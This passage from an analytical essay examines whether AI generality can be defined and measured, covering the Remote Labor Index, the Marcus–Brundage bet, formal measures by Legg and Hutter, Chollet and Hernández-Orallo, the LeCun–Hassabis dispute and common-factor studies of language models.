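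Proponents of this argument cite the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects assembled by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The Lowdown Blog (2026) quotes a researcher, Hausenloy, who blamed many of the failures on the agents' trouble understanding images and their lack of long-term memory, which left them unable to remember feedback over days and weeks.

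The agents did lack that kind of memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues score as a separate ability in their definition of AGI. But the index is poor evidence that this lack caused the failures. Each project was self-contained and came with a clear brief, so a newly hired freelancer could have done it without weeks of feedback. Nearly one in five had basic technical problems such as corrupt files, which memory of earlier projects would not have prevented. The agents are also more than a year old.

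The counter-argument is that a model can learn by reading, without any change to its network. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, about as much text as several long novels. The harness can save a note that the director hates pie charts and show it to the model every morning. Thousands of copies of the model could read the same note, whereas each new employee has to learn the director's preference separately.

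There is good evidence that saved text helps AI systems a lot. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning. Hindustan Times describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days, producing an operating system that ran on a laptop. The agents presumably produced far more text than any one of them could hold, so they must have passed on their progress through files and messages.

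A model may not use information even when it has it. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's own graphic style, but the model still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a clean one. On AA-Briefcase, the stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. An experienced employee gets these things right because she has absorbed the standard. A longer memory would not have helped a model that already had the examples.

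An agent that keeps notes on what it has learned could also gradually damage those notes by rewriting them as it works. Futurism's *Microsoft AI Researchers Just Discovered Something* describes an experiment in which leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, corrupted an average of 25% of document content during complex assignments.

So notes probably suffice for facts that someone can state, such as the supplier's recurring mistake. It is less clear that they suffice for taste or for knowing what to leave out. In Mollick's trial, the model fixed each fault within minutes once he pointed it out, but it found none of them by itself. We don't yet know whether such corrections would improve its next, unrelated project. To find out, researchers could keep one agent in the same job for several months and compare its mistakes in the first week with those in the last.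 OpenAI's rising success rate doesn't show this, because the company replaced its models between March and October.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024 the scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about AI's ability at ten dissimilar tasks. In shortened form, they are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invention.
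2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
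7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part. Both have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

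Under the bet's terms, ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges decides whether a task is feasible, even if nobody has attempted it. The bet excludes physical work, so a win would not meet Nilsson's standard.

Readers complained that few humans could do tasks 7, 8 or 9. Marcus and Brundage themselves describe four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. A system may fail only two tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of those three, and a system as versatile as an ordinary adult would lose. Losing would therefore be weak evidence against generality, though winning would be strong evidence for it. Another reader worried about flukes, because one brief without invented cases doesn't show that the next will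 have none.

The bet was still open in December 2026, and the evidence is uneven. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence for task 4, although its games do not test fast reactions. Mollick's checks of the Auden course found no major errors, which is encouraging for the biographies in task 3. The operating system shows that Fable 5.2 can write far more than a toy program, but the demonstration didn't establish that the code was free of bugs. The evidence on lawyers' work is less clear. One legal benchmark's main measure gives no credit to a submission with an invented citation, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed it more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. But nearly every model scored zero on law when GDPx came out.

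For task 10, OpenAI has used GPT-6 Astra to convert another model's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow into a checkable form, but the judges would want to see it succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Zvi's assessment of AI writing is evidence against AI having met the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks.

If the judges accept the first six tasks and the tenth, Brundage needs one more, most likely the ninth. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate, but the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery of Nobel calibre and how much of the work was Alpoge's.

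## Can generality be measured with a formula?

The Marcus–Brundage bet depends on ten tasks that two people picked, and the results on Agents' Last Exam and GDPx differ partly because their designers chose different work. A formula might remove this choice by fixing in advance which tasks count and how much each one counts. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The paper starts from a verbal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses each part of it mathematically.

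### Universal intelligence

An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

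Here π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The symbol μ stands for one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>. The Σ adds up the weighted rewards from all the environments.

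There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. The weights reward agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is incomplete, because a good reason to prefer simple explanations doesn't by itself justify caring most about success in simple environments.

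Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. According to Legg and Hutter, a crude learning program scores higher, even one that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation and acts at random one time in ten. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

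### A toy case

Suppose there are only four environments, A to D. A specialist is perfect in A and useless elsewhere, while an all-rounder scores 0.45 everywhere.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 0.45 |
| D | 1/8 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The specialist scores highest, although it fails in three of the four environments. If the one environment it handles well had been C, it would have scored 0.125. Deep Blue's low score therefore comes partly from its narrowness and partly from the length of the program needed to describe chess. A single weighted sum can't separate the range of environments an agent handles from how well it does in each or how much weight each carries.

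The toy case exaggerates the problem, since one environment among infinitely many would seldom carry half the weight. But the formula allows it, because the weights depend on a choice the formula leaves open.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the formula needs a *reference machine*. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Because the formula uses *K* as an exponent, a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, though the constant hardly matters in many other uses of *K*. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones as long as the machine was simple.

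Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one example environment, the agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward forever or none. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on that one action. With similar constructions, they proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum, and that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum.

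They call some of these machines unnatural, so the proofs don't show that sensible machines would disagree much. But nobody has found a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily the machines can imitate one another, but the stable distribution this method needs does not exist. We could instead require a machine that is easy to imitate on some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard machine.

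Reversing the weights in the toy case lowers the specialist's score from 0.5 to 0.125, while the all-rounder stays at 0.45, as it would under any weights that add up to 1. This stability is a better sign of breadth than the sum itself, although an agent that scores zero everywhere is just as stable.

Even with the machine fixed, nobody can compute the score, because no program can find *K* for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, does something similar with series of letters. The series *a, d, g, j* continues with *m* and has a complexity of 9, while *c, a, b,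 d, b, c, c, e, c, d* continues with *d* and has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter praised the C-Test as the only usable test derived from a formal definition by then, but objected that the solver only watches and never acts.

Universal intelligence also handles retasking oddly, because its formula doesn't include a stated goal. The agent learns what to do only from its rewards. An office move judged by speed and the same move judged by cost are two environments, and the agent has to discover which one it is in. Its observations can include a manager's instruction, but it must first learn that following instructions earns rewards. The sum includes environments whose goal changes midway, but the change usually makes the environment's program longer and so reduces its weight. Legg and Hutter wanted to capture flexibility. They point out that Kasparov would still play well if someone changed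 the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would need engineers. But a high score guarantees that sort of flexibility only for fairly simple changes.

### Why every measure favours some tasks

A formula for generality can't usefully give every problem the same weight, because all optimisation methods would then get the same score. Under David Wolpert and William Macready's *no-free-lunch theorem* of 1997, as stated by Chollet (2019) in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, any two such methods do equally well on average across every possible problem.

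A small search problem shows why. Each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens one box at a time. Whatever the opened boxes contain, each unopened box has a prize in exactly half of the remaining possible arrangements. So no order of opening is better on average across the eight arrangements, even if the searcher chooses each box based on what it has already found. If prizes tend to be next to each other, looking beside a prize finds others sooner, but the same strategy slows the search if prizes tend to be apart.

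Under the no-free-lunch theorem, a measure that counts all possible search problems equally gives every searcher the same score, so a measure that ranks searchers has to favour some problems over others. Legg and Hutter reply to critics that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence because it weights environments unequally. That is correct, but it also means that the ranking comes from the measure's preference for simple environments.

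Since someone has to choose a range of tasks, Chollet would instead choose those relevant to humans and stop claiming that the measure is universal. This is the better choice for judging whether an AI system could do a year of unrelated office projects, because such projects are a tiny and unusual part of all computable environments. But it brings back the disagreement over which human tasks matter and how much.

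### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet also disputes that performance is the right thing to measure. Developers can give a system high skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in the answers or by training it on unlimited examples. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, it is

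$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G}{P + E} \right]$$

*T* is a task within the chosen scope, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of solving it. *C* is a curriculum, meaning the situations and feedback the system encounters while learning, and *p* is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to skill level θ.

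In the fraction, *P*, for priors, is the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains at the start. *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. *G*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that would have handled the training perfectly.

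Suppose two systems learn to audit accounts equally well. *G* is 0.4 for both, and both receive experience worth 0.3, but one started with a tenth of the solution and the other with half. Adding what each system started with to its experience gives a denominator of 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the fraction is 1 for the system that knew less and 0.5 for the one that knew more.

Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments, because they judge only what an agent achieves. But the table would score zero under Chollet's formula, because a system that already has the answers doesn't need to generalise.

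Nobody can calculate *P* or *G* exactly, because both depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet calls it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. That excludes the comparison people most want to make, between a person and a language model trained on far more text than any person could read. He also says that the task values and the thresholds of sufficient skill are subjective. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, raises a more basic doubt about whether the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

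Chollet's practical substitute was ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids, designed to hold the formula's hard-to-measure terms constant instead of measuring them. Each puzzle comes with about three worked examples, which limits experience. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and shapes, close to what people are born with. But a system's score is the share of puzzles it solves, and Chollet lists the failure to quantify generalisation among ARC's weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring experience by counting actions, but like ARC, it doesn't account for what a model learned beforehand.

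Chollet's formula, like universal intelligence, has the fault of averaging over tasks, so very efficient learning in a few can make up for failure in the rest. His separate notion of a system's scope, the set of valued tasks it can learn to a sufficient standard, is closer to generality.

For retasking, Chollet's framework can measure how far apart two projects are. The distance is the share of the shortest solution to the new task that is still missing for someone who has the solution to the old one. It should be small when only the newsletter's metric changes, and large when an audit follows an office move. But a small change in a task's description can still make the task much harder for people. They are very good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a flat map. Chollet reports that when they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule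 of always going to the farthest point, even though only one word of the instructions has changed. Their visual strategies evidently work for finding short routes but not long ones.

Under the formula, the system also starts each task afresh, so its score doesn't reflect anything the system learned on earlier projects. Chollet notes that one could extend the formula to cover learning over a lifetime.

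### Separating capability from generality

Another approach is to stop looking for a single number. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, describe two agents that answer 24 questions, grouped into six tasks, with the same average score of 0.625. One agent gets the easy questions right and fails at harder ones. The other makes mistakes at every difficulty and misses all the questions in one subject area. Someone who checked only how much the scores vary from task to task would wrongly pick the second agent as more general, because the mix of questions in each task hides that agent's gap in knowledge.

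Their remedy is to arrange the questions by difficulty. Any agent with limited resources has to fail somewhere, so they call an agent fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and fails only above it. Write ψ(*h*) for the share of tasks of difficulty *h* at which an agent succeeds. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve, and generality, Γ, is a measure of how sharply the curve drops. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, gives the formulas:

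$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad\qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \;-\; \Psi^2}}$$

The square root is called the *spread*. It is zero if an agent succeeds at every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at every harder one, and it grows when the agent succeeds at some hard tasks but fails at easier ones.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
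| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing above | 2 | 0 | infinite |

A simple assistant that can do every easy job but no hard ones is therefore perfectly general. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that generality alone can't distinguish an agent with a limit of 5 from one with a limit of 2, although the first is clearly more capable. Evaluators need a measure of capability as well as one of generality.

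The difficulty curve can also show differences between agents that a weighted sum leaves out. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) splits such a sum into the results at each difficulty. For example, one agent may be worse than another at difficulty 3 but better at difficulty 7.

METR's time horizon comes from a similar curve, in which a task's difficulty is the time people need to complete it. The horizon roughly corresponds to capability, and the steepness of the curve to generality. GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others of similar length, and this kind of scatter lowers generality.

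The numbers still depend on what is in the test. On a set of letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found one person more general but less capable than a computer program. On another test, people and simple learning programs had about the same capability, but the programs were more general. This shows that the programs were more consistent on that one test, not that they could handle a wider range of work than people. A chess engine would likewise look extremely general on a test made up of chess problems.

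Evaluators must also decide what makes a task difficult. They can use features of the task, such as its size or the memory it requires, or they can count how many other agents fail it. The question of whether to walk to the car wash is easy if difficulty is based on human answers, but hard if it is based on answers from the models that got it wrong. Jaggedness is much the same as a large spread when difficulty is based on human performance, and some of it would disappear if difficulty were based on the performance of AI systems.

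This measure has the clearest implication for retasking. If a system's generality is very high, a manager can predict from a new project's difficulty whether the system will manage it, even if the project is unrelated to earlier ones. If its generality is low, success at an office move does little to predict how it will do at an equally difficult audit. These predictions concern skills the system already has, the only kind Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested. The same formulas could describe how well a system learns, but that would require different tests.

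### Does generality mean anything without a list of tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that calling a system AGI is not a definite claim until someone specifies the tasks, their *distribution* (how often each one comes up), the measure of performance and the resources allowed. One of Majumdar's conditions for AGI is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set standard with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from the distribution, where δ is the failure rate the evaluator will tolerate.

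Majumdar proves that whether a system has breadth depends on the distribution of tasks by comparing two distributions, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. The system has breadth under the first and lacks it under the second. This is true, but a distribution with one task can't test generality. By the same reasoning, "good at mathematics" would be meaningless, because an examiner could always set an exam consisting only of a question the student can't answer.

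Majumdar also concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI. The proof doesn't establish this, because it adds a task that the system fails, and that task's share of the distribution has to be larger than δ. Suppose the evaluator tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the system currently fails on 1%. The added task must then make up just over 4% of the distribution for the system to fall below the standard. Only a system already at the limit can lose its status through an arbitrarily small change.

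A claim of generality still has to name a range of tasks, though not one exact distribution. Majumdar allows claims about a specified class of distributions. In the toy case, the all-rounder beats the specialist whenever environment A has a weight below 0.45. People who disagree about the exact weights can therefore agree on which agent does better overall, provided none of them thinks A matters nearly as much as everything else combined. Requiring success under every possible distribution would be too strict, because Majumdar proves that an agent's lowest average over all distributions is its score on its worst task, and people also do badly on some tasks.

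*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that sorting tasks by difficulty makes generality stable when the task distribution changes. The difficulty curve does stay the same if a test includes more hard tasks and fewer easy ones. But each point on the curve is an average over tasks of equal difficulty, so it moves if someone replaces chess problems with equally difficult audits.

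Their formula can also give a more capable agent a lower generality score, because it measures how far an agent's successes lie from their average difficulty. An agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 scores about 0.31, while one that is perfect only up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.22. Hernández-Orallo's version avoids this problem.

The essay from If Anyone Builds It concedes that nobody can yet quantify challenges and environments well enough to define generality formally. The measures above support this, since they weight tasks differently. But any reasonable weighting of a year's office projects would rank a system that can do most of them above one that can only play chess.

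Majumdar's framework is still useful for retasking, because giving a system new work changes its distribution of tasks. Suppose a system always succeeds at office moves and always fails at audits. If δ is 5%, the system meets the standard as long as audits make up no more than 5% of its work. If the company then assigns it only audits, it fails every time, and no one could have predicted this from its perfect record on office moves.

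## Are humans general, and must generality sit in one system?

Most tests of generality use people as the reference point, which makes sense only if people are general. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, thinks they aren't, and said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument and the public reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

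LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. People play chess badly because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible continuations, and robots still can't do what any cat can. In his view, people's sense that they are general is an illusion. In an earlier talk, described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, he put this almost as a tautology, saying that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine.

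Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. He called a system general if its architecture could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and large AI models to be approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

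The Turing-machine argument relies on too weak a standard of generality. With unlimited time and memory, the processor in an electric toothbrush could also run any program, including any learning program, so by this standard it would be as general as a person. The invention of chess and aircraft is better evidence of human generality, because people managed it with limited memory and short lives.

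### Does "general" mean "over everything"?

In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the dispute into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reject two common reasons for calling people general: that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, and that humans can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. They argue that both reasons define generality by what people do and then treat people as the model of it.

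Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good only by human standards, and that chess is one of many tasks to which people can't adapt at a high level.

But this concerns how well people play chess, not whether they can play it. An accountant can do long division even though a calculator does it better. If competence meant coming close to the best possible performance, people would be competent at very little, and the word would be useless for deciding whom to hire. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention only in passing, is a better example of a limit on the range of human abilities, because most people can't do it at all.

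They also reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they think is far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true of people, but it is also true of every physical system, so it doesn't show that humans are especially narrow. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, made a similar argument to theirs in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* in 2014, saying that people would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated Turing machine picked at random. Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that nothing with limited computing power could predict such machines.

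In everyday use, too, "general" means covering a wide range, not everything. A general practitioner treats many kinds of complaints but refers some patients to specialists. The office worker likewise counts as more general than a chess engine because the worker's range is wider, even though it is incomplete.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for any definition of the goal of AI research. The definition must be feasible, meaning that a finite system could meet it; internally consistent, so that one presented as general is in fact general; and assessable, with a clear measure of progress. In their view, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence isn't feasible, because it covers every computable environment. Definitions based on matching an educated adult aren't consistent, because the human range is limited. OpenAI's definition, which requires systems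 to outperform people at most economically valuable work, isn't assessable, because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks.

No definition of general intelligence can pass both the feasibility and consistency tests as the paper applies them. If a definition covers everything, no finite system can meet it, and if it covers less, the paper doesn't accept it as general. This result follows from how the paper reads the word "general". The paper anticipates this complaint and replies that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, since the belief that people are general has led some researchers to aim only at imitating them. That is a reasonable warning about what to build, but we can still compare how wide two systems' ranges are.

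Their replacement is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They leave "useful" open, but mention economic value and agreement in society as possible standards.

This is a demanding version of generality, because it requires everything people can do and more. Goldfeder and colleagues say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they object to his calling such a system general and to his using human intelligence as the benchmark. Like him, they judge a system by what it can learn rather than what it can already do.

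The proposed measure, however, does not cover the range of tasks a system can learn. AlphaZero overtook the best chess engine after four hours of training, but no amount of training would have taught it to audit accounts. An evaluator would find this limit only by choosing a range of tasks and trying the system on them. "Any task humans can do" is at least as long a list as "most economically valuable work", so the objection to OpenAI's definition applies here too. In both cases the practical answer is to test a sample of the tasks.

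Learning speed also depends on whether it is measured by elapsed time or by amount of practice. AlphaZero learned in little time, but it played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. A manager who wants an audit by Friday cares about elapsed time.

The paper's more distinctive claim is that specialists will outperform generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI system that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict protein structures.

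Results from 2026 are less favourable to specialist systems. General models have beaten the best classical planner tested at solving competition problems, and most purpose-built systems at controlling a simulated robot. Cost may still keep specialist systems in use even where a general model gets better results.

### One capacity or many?

If people are general in the ordinary sense, their generality might come from a single ability or from many separate ones. In *General intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans have a central ability to learn new domains. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet they learn far more kinds of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

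The essay from If Anyone Builds It adds that our distant ancestors never worked with skyscrapers or moon rockets, so natural selection can't have put the skill of building them into our genes. People must have learned it with abilities that evolved for something else.

This is a strong argument that people can learn widely, but a weaker one that a single capacity is responsible. Yudkowsky refers to "some set of factors", which could include language, imitation and planning. Biologists and psychologists also disagree about this. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* quotes the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, who argue that general mechanisms are inevitably weak and that evolution favours a specialised module for each recurring problem. The paper itself argues that general learning is a powerful tool for problems that did not recur. *Evolution of general intelligence* finds signs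 of general intelligence in rodents and primates, and emphasises how much animals' skills depend on social input as they grow up.

Armstrong doubted that a generalist would be worth building even if it were possible. In his toy model, an intelligence has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Suppose the following three designs take equal effort to build.

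| Design | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores favours balance, since one very low score drags down the product, but the specialist still has the higher product. Armstrong also supposed that abilities are hard to combine, so putting a social specialist and a spatial specialist into one brain gives scores of only 21, 21 and 5. The combination has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone. If each ability kept its full strength, the power would be 50,000. The model's result therefore depends almost entirely on how much is lost when abilities are combined, a number Armstrong chose to show what was possible and did not base on any measurement.

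Wei Dai objected that if specialised intelligences were so effective, evolution would already have filled the world with them. Instead, one species learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any animal specialised in them. Armstrong thought evolution was a poor guide here, and pointed out that human power took a long time to develop because each generation built on the work of earlier ones. Another commenter suggested as a compromise that the general part of the mind is a *skill acquisition module*, which does little by itself but produces specialised skills through practice.

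Armstrong based part of his case on AI's history. By 2014, AI had mastered chess and *Jeopardy!* and could drive cars, but each task had its own system that could do little else, and he took this as evidence against general systems. Large language models are now evidence for them, because the same model can write software, play unfamiliar games and plan an audit.

### What correlated scores can show

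Statistics offers another way to look for a single capacity. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a common factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. To find such a factor, researchers usually look for the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, that combination accounts for a share of

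$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The largest single factor explains 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, and 52% if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4. In people it typically explains 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The factor is also stable, since different sets of tests rank people in almost the same order, and it helps to predict how they will do at school and at work.

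Researchers disagree about what produces *g*. It could reflect one property of the brain, such as how fast it processes information. Scores might instead correlate because each test draws on many small processes and the tests share some of them. Abilities may also help one another develop, as reading helps with history. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, commenters compared *g* to a "sports quotient". Nobody has a separate organ for sport, but results in different sports still correlate, because someone with a bad leg will do poorly at almost all of them.

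As Krakauer points out, *g* describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities there are. So whatever its cause, it doesn't measure generality as a range of goals. If a hundred office workers could all handle the move, the audit and the newsletter equally well, their scores wouldn't vary and there would be no *g*. A hundred chess programs of different strengths would show a very strong common factor on ten sets of chess problems, even though none of them could do an audit.

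Language models show a common factor too. Haznitrama and colleagues found one when they analysed the scores of 156 models on standard benchmarks. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of psychologists' tasks, such as repeating digits backwards or working out what a character in a story falsely believes. The table gives the share of variation that the largest factor explained in each study, along with an earlier result from Ilić and Gignac that Krakauer cites.

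| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

The high figures have fairly ordinary explanations. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which by itself makes scores correlate. Removing the trend over time lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. In *CogBattery*, the common factor correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's size, and its share fell to 27% once Hou and colleagues adjusted every task for size. Size may therefore improve a model's scores on many tasks, much as a healthy body helps a person in many sports.

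Krakauer also reports that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He takes this as a sign that models are specialising, particularly since some developers began training them to reason at length. But he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When every model scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly random, which lowers correlations even if the models are as general as before.

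Some of Krakauer's evidence for hidden specialisation is an artefact of his method. After removing the common factor from five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally, as this one did, forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They linked competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

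*CogBattery* tested whether human categories of ability apply to models. Its 13 tasks came from five areas of psychology, including working memory and social reasoning. If these areas were real abilities in models, a model's score on one working-memory task should help predict its score on another, beyond what its general level predicts. Adding scores from the same area reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which chance could explain. Of the 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping. In simulations, the test usually detected groups as distinct as those in human data.

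Hou and colleagues found this in open-weight models, most of them small, and did not test the leading closed ones. Studies also disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In a further analysis, Ilić and Gignac found one factor that affected every benchmark and another that covered reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

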